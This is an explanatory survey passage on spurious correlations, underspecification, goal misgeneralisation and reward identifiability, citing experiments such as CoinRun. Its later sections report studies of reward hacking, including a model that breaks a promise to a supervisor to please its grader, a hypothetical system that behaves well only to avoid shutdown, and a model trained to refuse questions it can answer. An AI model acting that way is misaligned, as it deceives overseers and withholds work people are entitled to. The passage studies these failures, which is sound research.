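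Suppose x and r are independent with mean zero, and let V be the variance of b·r. With unlimited training data, the model with all the features has a mean squared error of 1 + (1 − s)²V, and the causal model, which uses x alone, has an error of 1 + s²V. The causal model therefore has the lower error only if s is below one half, so an unstable relation is still worth using if it keeps more than half its strength. With V = 1, the errors are 1 and 2 if nothing changes (s = 1), and 5 and 2 if the relation reverses (s = −1).

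The reply explains Nastl and Hardt's result, but it isn't encouraging for anyone hoping to use causal knowledge to choose robust features. Two researchers chose features after consulting the literature and a medical practitioner, and those features were often less stable than the ones they left out. In one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, accuracy in the new environment improved when they removed the skill that the question tested, even though that skill is clearly a cause.

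### Accuracy before and after a shift

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that, for many distribution shifts, models that were more accurate before the shift were generally more accurate after it, although accuracy usually fell. The relationship between the two accuracies was nearly linear across many models with different architectures and hyperparameters. The shifts included new versions of standard image collections, satellite images from other times and places, and wildlife photographs from new locations. If spurious features often did harm, we would expect the opposite pattern, because models that exploited them would tend to score higher on the training distribution and lower after a shift.

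This pattern is compatible with heavy reliance on a spurious feature. For example, if Colored MNIST models each follow colour on a random fraction t of images and shape on the rest, their training accuracy is 75 + 10t percent. If colour agrees with the label in 80% of test images, their test accuracy is 75 + 5t percent, so the models that use colour most are the most accurate both before and after the shift. If colour agrees in only 10% of test images, test accuracy is 75 − 65t percent and the line slopes steeply downwards. The slope becomes negative when colour agrees with the label in fewer than 75% of test images, the rate at which shape agrees.

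In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive general conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features. They show that the positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy disappears when these conditions hold, but find it in most of the leading benchmarks they examine. They conclude that these benchmarks can't measure robustness to spurious features, and recommend looking for data in which a natural event, such as a pandemic, has broken the usual associations.

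Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest images in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that learned to look for the tube could do well on those images but miss patients who had not yet been treated.

Whether a benchmark is misspecified depends on its purpose. The positive correlations are poor evidence that models ignore spurious features, but they do suggest that harmful reversals were uncommon in the data researchers had collected. Estimating how common such reversals are in deployment would require a representative sample of deployment settings, and nobody selected these benchmarks to be representative.

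An average over a whole test set can also hide failures on part of it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard benchmarks contain large subsets on which models with higher training accuracy do worse. Some of these subsets include more than half of the test data, and the correlation between training accuracy and subset accuracy falls as low as −0.9. In the calculation above, with colour agreeing with the label in 80% of test images, accuracy on the other 20% is 75(1 − t) percent. Accuracy on that 20% falls as the models rely more on colour, even though accuracy on the whole test set rises.

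Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found the subsets by searching for negative correlations, and such a search could find some by chance. The more persuasive evidence is that the subsets are large and their members share recognisable features. They also differ from the examples that models most often get wrong, for which the correlation is close to zero.

The correlation between accuracy before and after a shift can also be negative for a whole test set. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in synthetic and real data that combine noisy labels with irrelevant features. In a synthetic task with noisy labels, enlarging the training set raised accuracy on the training distribution but lowered it after the shift.

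### Equal scores and different predictors

The two-worlds proofs would matter less if training always returned the same good predictor, but *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows that it often doesn't. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if the procedure can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The researchers trained several copies of the same model, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the training examples. They did this for image classifiers, models that diagnose conditions from images of the retina or skin, and the language model BERT. The copies had similar held-out accuracy but behaved differently on stress tests, which used deliberately changed data.

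Ordinary training can produce such rival predictors, so they are not just inventions for a proof. Developers usually choose models by held-out accuracy, which gives them no reason to prefer one copy of a network to another trained from a different seed. If the copies disagree after a shift, at least some of them are wrong, but agreement doesn't show that they use stable features. On Colored MNIST, for example, networks trained by ERM should rely on colour whatever the seed.

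### Which predictor training favours

Networks tend to rely on simple features. This bias helps when the stable feature is simpler than the spurious one, as in MCOLOR, which swaps the roles of colour and digit shape in Colored MNIST so that colour is the stable feature. It hurts when the spurious feature is simpler, as a green background is simpler than the shape of a cow.

The optimiser's settings affect this bias. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studies the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts a network's weights. In the main experiments, a "core" feature always determines the label, while a spurious feature that is easier to learn usually matches the label in training. For example, each image in one dataset contains two digits. The left digit determines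 the label, and the brighter right digit matches the label in 97.5% of training images. In the test images, the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

Barsbey and colleagues found that networks trained with larger learning rates were more accurate on such tests and relied more on the core feature, across a range of datasets, architectures and optimisers. Their analysis suggests that confident mistakes on training examples where the spurious feature gives the wrong answer are important to this effect.

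Such mistakes may matter because of how the usual logistic loss weights examples. The size of an example's gradient at the network's output is proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. Suppose 2.5% of training examples in a two-class task are exceptions, and the network follows the spurious feature. If it gives 60% probability to the label that this feature indicates, the exceptions supply about 4% of the total gradient size. At 99.9%, they supply about 96%. A network that becomes overconfident early is therefore pushed strongly to learn the core feature.

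In these datasets, the spurious feature has exceptions in training and the core feature has none. The core feature is therefore the better predictor in training, and a large learning rate helps the network find it. In the original Colored MNIST, shape has more exceptions than colour, so giving exceptions more influence would presumably push a network towards colour. A bias towards the feature with the fewest exceptions favours the stable feature only if that feature is the better predictor in training.

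### What broad training data change

Pretraining on large and varied data can change which predictor a network learns from a smaller dataset. In *Accuracy on the Line*, models pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, followed a different trend on the wildlife photographs from models trained only on those photographs. CLIP, a more recent model, learned from a far larger set of images and captions from the web. HyperAI's leaderboard *Domain Generalization On Domainnet* lists an accuracy of 65.5% for a method based on CLIP, while ERM scored 41.2% on the same collection in DomainBed. The two results also differ in network and method, so they don't show how much of the gain came from pretraining.

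Such scores are also hard to interpret as evidence about shifts. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) explain in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that older tests used image styles strictly absent from the training data, whereas web-scale datasets cover so many styles that they may well include the test's own. This helps users because fewer inputs fall outside the training support, but it also means that a high score doesn't show that the model can handle a truly new environment.

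The variety of the data can matter more than its quantity. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies models that learn from many prediction tasks and then predict labels in new tables. One table can supply many tasks, since any column can serve as the label and any selection of the others as features. A table with ten columns gives 10 × 2⁹, or 5,120 tasks. The experiment varied only the number of tasks and kept each dataset the same size. With five tasks, performance on new tables was barely better than chance, and with tens of thousands it was good. But these models receive labelled examples from the new table, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would still perform well if the meaning of the features later changed.

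*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests spurious correlations more directly, in models that answer questions about images. The researchers fine-tuned two fairly small models (7 and 11 billion parameters) on examples of many spurious correlations, then tested them on other types. Fine-tuning on more correlations raised accuracy on the new types but lowered it on ordinary images. The researchers suspect that the models may have learned new shortcuts. A model that learned to reject whatever answer the context suggests, for instance, would do better on images chosen for their misleading context but worse on others.

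Broad data can weaken a two-worlds argument by providing exceptions. Suppose someone adds digits with random colours to the Colored MNIST training data. Once these make up more than two sevenths of the total, colour agrees with the label less than 75% of the time overall, and ERM should switch to shape. But if the new images also differ in some other way, such as thicker strokes, a flexible network can learn to use colour only on images that resemble the originals. It would then still fail on test images that look like the originals but have the colours reversed.

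Broad data can also supply background knowledge. A model that has learned from much of the web may, like a person, have a bias against the world in which a yellow pixel turns cats into dogs. Such a bias rules out many of the artificial second worlds, but not those that match the first on everything anyone has recorded. For example, a drug could help patients in one world and harm them in another, even though both worlds have the same hospital records. Telling these worlds apart would require a different kind of evidence, such as a randomised trial, or an assumption about how doctors choose which patients get the drug.

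## Why training data leave a learner's objective undetermined

The two-worlds argument also applies to goals. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions and receives a numerical reward at each step. Training adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to increase this reward. The reward function corresponds to the labelling rule in supervised learning. If two reward functions agree throughout training but favour different actions afterwards, the agent's experience in training is consistent with both.

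### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the game so that in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Reaching it earned 10 points and ended the episode, and nothing else earned any points. Two reward functions fit this description:

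- R_coin is 10 when the agent reaches the coin and 0 otherwise.
- R_end is 10 when the agent reaches the end of the level and 0 otherwise.

The coin is at the end of every training level, so the two functions give the same reward at every step, whatever the agent does.

Now suppose the coin is on a side platform halfway along, and an episode ends when the agent reaches either the coin or the end. Let p be the probability that a policy reaches the coin, and q the probability that it reaches the end. Its expected reward is 10p under R_coin and 10q under R_end. Since p + q is at most 1, these two expected rewards add up to at most 10, so at least one of them is 5 or less. A policy designed for either function could earn 10 under that function. Therefore, no training method that uses only the original levels can guarantee more than half of the achievable reward under both functions.

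This argument works only if the goals conflict. If the episode continued after the agent picked up the coin, a policy that collected the coin and then ran to the end would satisfy both functions.

### What trained agents pursued

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels and tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent still acts competently after a shift but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It differs from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

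Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation reduced it further. A single level where the agent can reach the end without the coin is enough in principle to distinguish R_coin from R_end, but such levels have to be common enough to change what the agent learns. In a similar experiment, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around that corner, so going to the corner no longer always earned the reward. The agents still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

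Sometimes it isn't clear which goal is the right one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things.

A trained system may also lack a single goal. The CoinRun agents had two parts, an "actor" that chose actions and a "critic" that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin did not discernibly change them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. So the actor behaved as if its goal were to move right, while the critic gave the highest value to reaching the wall.

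*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the concept beyond reinforcement learning. Under its definition, a model misgeneralises its goal if it could easily do the intended task in the new setting but its behaviour fits some other goal. The model does not need an internal representation of either goal. In one example, the researchers gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression with two unknown variables, such as j + o − 6, after asking for their values. Gopher then did well on expressions with one or three unknowns, but it asked "What's 6?" when told to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns.

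"Ask for every unknown value" and "ask at least one question, then answer" both fit the ten dialogues. Unlike in CoinRun, the learner had evidence for the intended goal, because the prompt also instructed it to answer once it had the value of every variable.

### Reward functions that produce the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, has a related problem, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out the exact extent of this ambiguity for environments with finitely many states and actions. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. An optimal policy maximises the expected return.

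Potential shaping changes a reward function without changing the optimal policies. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. When the discounted rewards are summed over a whole run, the additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, and the policies' ranking stays the same.

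Skalse and colleagues prove that a second reward function R₂ has the same optimal policies as a first function R₁ if and only if there is a function Ψ such that, for every state s and action a,

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Here Ψ(s) is the best expected return from s under R₂. Anyone can construct such an R₂ by choosing Ψ freely, setting the rewards of the optimal actions to give equality, and making the rewards of all other actions lower by any amount. For example, suppose two actions both end the episode, and R₁ gives them 10 and 0. A function that gives them 10 and 9 has the same optimal action, and so does one that gives them −1 and −1,000.

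This ambiguity matters when the environment changes, though not if someone only wants an optimal policy for the same environment. Suppose an action ends the episode with one of two equally likely outcomes and earns 5 on average. The outcomes could be worth 5 + x and 5 − x for any x. If the first outcome has a probability of 80% in a new environment, the average reward becomes 5 + 0.6x, which could be any number.

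Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the data depend on the reward function only through the expected return of each action, as an optimal policy does, then they place no constraint on the expected reward of any action whose outcome probabilities differ in the new environment. The result is this strong only because the reward can depend on the outcome of an action, as well as on the state and the action.

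Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity, much as labelled environments do for predictors. In the example, if the learner also found that the action earned 8 on average in the new environment, x would have to be 5 and the outcomes would be worth 10 and 0.

Human comparisons of behaviour contain more information about the reward than an optimal policy does. Suppose people sometimes make mistakes when comparing two pieces of behaviour, and do so more often when the returns are close. Under a common model of these mistakes, if people prefer A to B 73% of the time, the return of A is higher by 1. Error-free comparisons would show only that A is better. With unlimited data, the noisy comparisons determine the reward for every transition that can occur in the environment, but only if the model of people's mistakes is correct. They give no information about the reward for transitions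 that cannot occur, such as reaching a coin halfway along a CoinRun training level.

### Separating goals from mistakes

Those results on behaviour assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner, which maps a reward function to a policy and includes all the agent's biases and limitations. The observer knows the policy perfectly and wants to find the reward function.

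Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because one possible planner outputs that policy whatever the reward function is. So an agent that runs past a coin may want to reach the end, want to avoid the coin, or want the coin and be bad at getting it. Observing the agent in many environments does not necessarily remove this ambiguity, unlike the ambiguities that Skalse and colleagues describe.

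Because of this ambiguity, someone who wants to act on the agent's behalf may choose a policy that does badly under the agent's true reward. Take any reward function R and its negative, −R. A policy's regret under R (its shortfall from the best possible return) and its regret under −R add up to the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns under R, so at least one of them is at least half of that difference. An observer who can't tell R from −R therefore can't choose a policy that guarantees regret below half of the maximum.

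A preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann take a sensible explanation of someone's behaviour and construct another explanation of the same behaviour by negating the reward function and using a planner that minimises whatever the original planner would maximise. The second explanation is barely more complex than the first, and it implies that the person wants the opposite of what we would think. Some of the simplest explanations are degenerate. One is that the person has no preferences and just follows the policy. Another is that the person greedily maximises a reward function that rewards exactly the actions they take.

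Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of human biases would be much more complex than these. Simplicity also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, though their argument covers any language that can briefly express negation and a few similar operations. They conclude that people who agree about what others want must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about plausible goals and errors that observation alone does not supply.

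The distinction between goal misgeneralisation and incompetence also relies on such assumptions. Langosco and colleagues propose testing whether a mixture of reward-maximising agents explains the behaviour better than a mixture of arbitrary policies. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of over 99.9% that a policy that went to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 7% for a policy that mostly moved at random. But they had to choose the list of possible goals and the prior probabilities, and they note that choosing them is generally hard in larger environments.

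### Predicting an agent's choices after a shift

Even an observer who knows the agent's goal may be unable to predict its behaviour, because the agent's choices also depend on what it believes about the new environment. Richens and Everitt's theorem shows that watching an agent respond to enough different shifts can reveal its causal model. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an observer who sees only the training environment. They assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions there and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to its causal model.

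In the main example, an agent chooses between two treatments and tries to maximise the share of patients who do well. A second drug then sets every patient's blood pressure to a healthy level, which 40% of patients had in training. The table shows the success rates the agent would expect under each of two possible models that produce the same training data.

| Treatment | Training | With the second drug, first model | With the second drug, second model |
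|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An agent with the first model would choose treatment 1, and an agent with the second would choose treatment 0. The observer cannot tell which model the agent has.

The observer can still calculate how much the agent could believe the treatments differ. Among the 40% of patients with healthy blood pressure in training, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. For the other 60%, the data do not show what would happen if their blood pressure were healthy. So the agent may believe that treatment 1 would help between 40% and 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 between 20% and 80%. These ranges overlap, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

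If 80% of patients had healthy blood pressure in training, and the treatments worked as well among them as before, the ranges would be 80% to 100% and 40% to 60%. These ranges don't overlap, so the agent would certainly choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that this comparison is exact for interventions of this kind, where the agent knows which values the intervention sets. If the ranges overlap, at least one model that fits the behaviour favours treatment 1 and at least one other favours treatment 2.

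Vaguer information about the shift makes an agent's decisions harder to predict. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows which variables have changed but not how, its past behaviour rules out no decision in the new environment. Unlabelled data from that environment can help if the agent uses it to update its model.

Prediction is also harder if the agent has learned a proxy for the recorded utility. Suppose the proxy is good in at least 90% of the cases where the recorded outcome is good. In the original example, the agent could then rate treatment 1 as up to 64 percentage points worse than treatment 0, compared with 40 points if its utility were known. Without any assumption about how the proxy relates to the recorded utility, behaviour does not constrain the agent's choice.

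### What agents can find out by acting

The analogy with supervised learning is limited because most of the earlier impossibility results concern learners that passively receive data, while an agent intervenes in its environment whenever it acts. An agent can therefore learn things that cannot be identified from observation alone, but only about what its actions can change. No action in CoinRun moves the coin, so exploration could not show the agent that the coin matters more than the end of the level.

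A learner can also pursue the wrong goal in a new setting even when its training data distinguish that goal from the intended one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key and earned a reward. Collecting a key earned nothing by itself, as the agent had experienced in training. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

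Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in a game where an agent earned rewards for collecting apples and could pick up shields against monsters. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

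The CoinRun training levels lack the information needed to identify the goal. The other two games provided that information, but ignoring it reduced the agent's reward so little that training did not correct the mistake. More training of the same kind might therefore help in those two games but not in CoinRun.

### The cause of a label and the designer's intention

In these games, the programmed reward is what the designers wanted. When people supply the rewards, the reward can also differ from what the designers want, and causal knowledge of the training process cannot remove that difference. A response's quality affects how good it looks to a rater, and that impression determines the rating. A method that correctly identifies the direct cause of the rating will therefore find the rater's belief about the response's quality.

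Suppose raters approve 95% of correct answers and 90% of wrong answers that look convincing, whatever the topic. A model that predicts approval from how convincing an answer looks relies on a stable feature, so its predictions remain accurate when the topics change or wrong answers become more common. An experiment that made wrong answers look more convincing would raise their ratings, confirming that looking convincing causes approval. But the designer wanted correct answers, and the model would approve most of the convincing wrong ones.

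Shah and colleagues distinguish the objective the designers intend, the objective they use to train the system, and the objective that best describes the system's behaviour. Goal misgeneralisation is a mismatch between the training objective and the one that describes the behaviour. Mistaken ratings instead make the training objective differ from the intended one.

It can be hard to tell which mismatch caused a failure. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have included few harmful questions, so the ratings fitted the goal "give an informative answer" as well as they fitted the intended one. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the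 model learned what the raters rewarded. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters disagreed about such answers, and Shah and colleagues regard the case as unresolved.

### Which goal a model learns

Several goals can be consistent with the same training data. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical systems that behave identically in training. One does its task as intended, while the other has a different goal but behaves well because it knows that its developers might otherwise shut it down. We cannot tell from the training data which system we have, and the example does not establish how likely the second one is. As with predictors, which goal a model learns depends on the inductive bias of the network and the training method.

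Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse this choice in a simple model. A system follows policy i with probability w_i, and reinforcement learning adjusts only these probabilities. Let r_i be the average training reward of policy i, r* the highest of these rewards, and r̄ the system's current average. Policies with less than the highest reward gradually disappear. For two policies i and j that both earn r*, the logarithm of w_i/w_j changes at the rate

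(w_i − w_j)(r* − r̄).

Policies i and j earn the same reward, but if i starts out more probable than j, training increases its advantage for as long as the system still sometimes follows worse policies.

Barzdukas and colleagues also demonstrated the effect of selecting policies by training reward alone in a small language model, which they first trained to imitate two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions correctly when they were labeled "Distribution: A" and refused when they were labeled "Distribution: B". "Bob" did the reverse. The model imitated each about half the time. Reinforcement learning on questions labeled A then made it imitate Alice almost always. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labeled B. The model could still answer these questions correctly, but it refused to, as Alice did. Because the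 researchers deliberately trained both policies into the model, the experiment shows that such a failure is possible but not that it is common.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the training questions left the objective ambiguous because the correct option was always A. "Choose the correct answer" and "choose A" therefore earned the same reward, and the trained model learned to choose answers by position.

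A more worrying ambiguity is between doing what the developer wants and doing what is rewarded by the grader, which is whatever scores the model's outputs, often another program. The two goals lead to identical behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two goals by changing the model's beliefs. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

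They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A model that followed the leadership's wishes would have shown the opposite pattern. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while its preferences between other authorities changed little.

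The experiment separates the two goals by intervening on the model itself; more observations of the model's ordinary behaviour would not have done so. However, Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

They also warn that more varied training may not remove this kind of proxy. In CoinRun, an agent that pursues the wrong goal earns less reward when the coin is moved. But a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on any new task, because the grader also scores that task.

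### Training on levels where the goals differ

If pursuing the proxy earns less reward on some levels, training on those levels can help rule it out. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study how common such "distinguishing" levels need to be. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of the levels in a maze game have the cheese away from its usual corner. A policy that always goes to the corner then has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops once a policy's average return is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may produce this policy, which could fail on nearly every level when the cheese is usually somewhere else.

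They propose training for minimax regret instead. An adversary chooses the levels on which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent tries to minimize this regret. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy has zero regret on every level. If training gets within ε of this ideal, the agent's regret is at most ε on each level, and so at most ε on any mixture of them. This guarantee covers every shift among the levels the adversary can choose.

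The adversary has to look for high regret, not just low reward, because some mazes are impossible to solve. An adversary that only minimised the agent's reward could repeatedly choose those mazes and teach the agent nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training for the highest worst-case reward can produce goal misgeneralisation in such settings.

They compared ordinary training with two existing methods that keep a store of high-regret levels and train on them repeatedly. In two of the three games, ordinary training led to goal misgeneralisation until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent it. When the cheese was usually in the corner, the regret-based methods all worked with 1% distinguishing levels, while ordinary training failed. The most flexible method, when given the exact best return for each level, worked in all three games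 even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

In practice, a method usually has to estimate the best return, for example from the highest score the agent has achieved so far. In a game with keys and chests, this estimate was poor because the agent rarely achieved a high score on distinguishing levels, and the most flexible method did worse than ordinary training. The methods also need to find distinguishing levels. When the original set contained none, the most flexible method succeeded only if its random edits could create them.

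Even a perfect adversary would rely on two assumptions that Abdel Sadek and colleagues state: the agent can train on levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, and the reward on those levels is correct. In CoinRun, someone has to decide whether reaching the end without the coin earns 10 points or none. That decision supplies the information that the original training levels lacked. The adversary finds the levels where the decision matters, so no one has to guess the proxy in advance.

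Varied training data may not help if they don't vary in the relevant way. In another of Barzdukas and colleagues' constructions, reinforcement learning on any three of six kinds of task made a model refuse the other three. They also built a model that improved on tasks dated 2025 when trained on them but still did poorly on tasks dated 2026 and 2027. Further training on the 2026 tasks fixed its performance on those, but it still did poorly on the 2027 tasks.

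### Asking for help

If developers cannot anticipate every shift, an agent could ask for help in unfamiliar situations. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. The agent had learned with the coin at the end of each level, while its mentor had learned with the coin in random places. Whenever the agent asked for help, the mentor chose the agent's next action.

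Asking for help always improved the results, but when the agent asked because it was uncertain which action to take, it mostly asked at the far wall, after it had already passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better. Methods based on detecting unusual images or unusual patterns in the agent's internal state did about as well as asking at random.

To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. Both did far better than the other methods. The first received the game's images and asked for help in 11.4% of the steps in which the coin was visible, and never when it was not. The second received only the original agent's internal state. It asked in 13.4% of steps without a coin in view and 6.1% of steps with one, mainly near ledges, where the coin often was.

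This suggests that the agent's internal state didn't represent the coin at all. Such an agent can't notice that the coin has moved, so it has no reason to ask. But the evidence is mixed. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained without randomised levels missed the moved coin less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so they must have responded to it a little.
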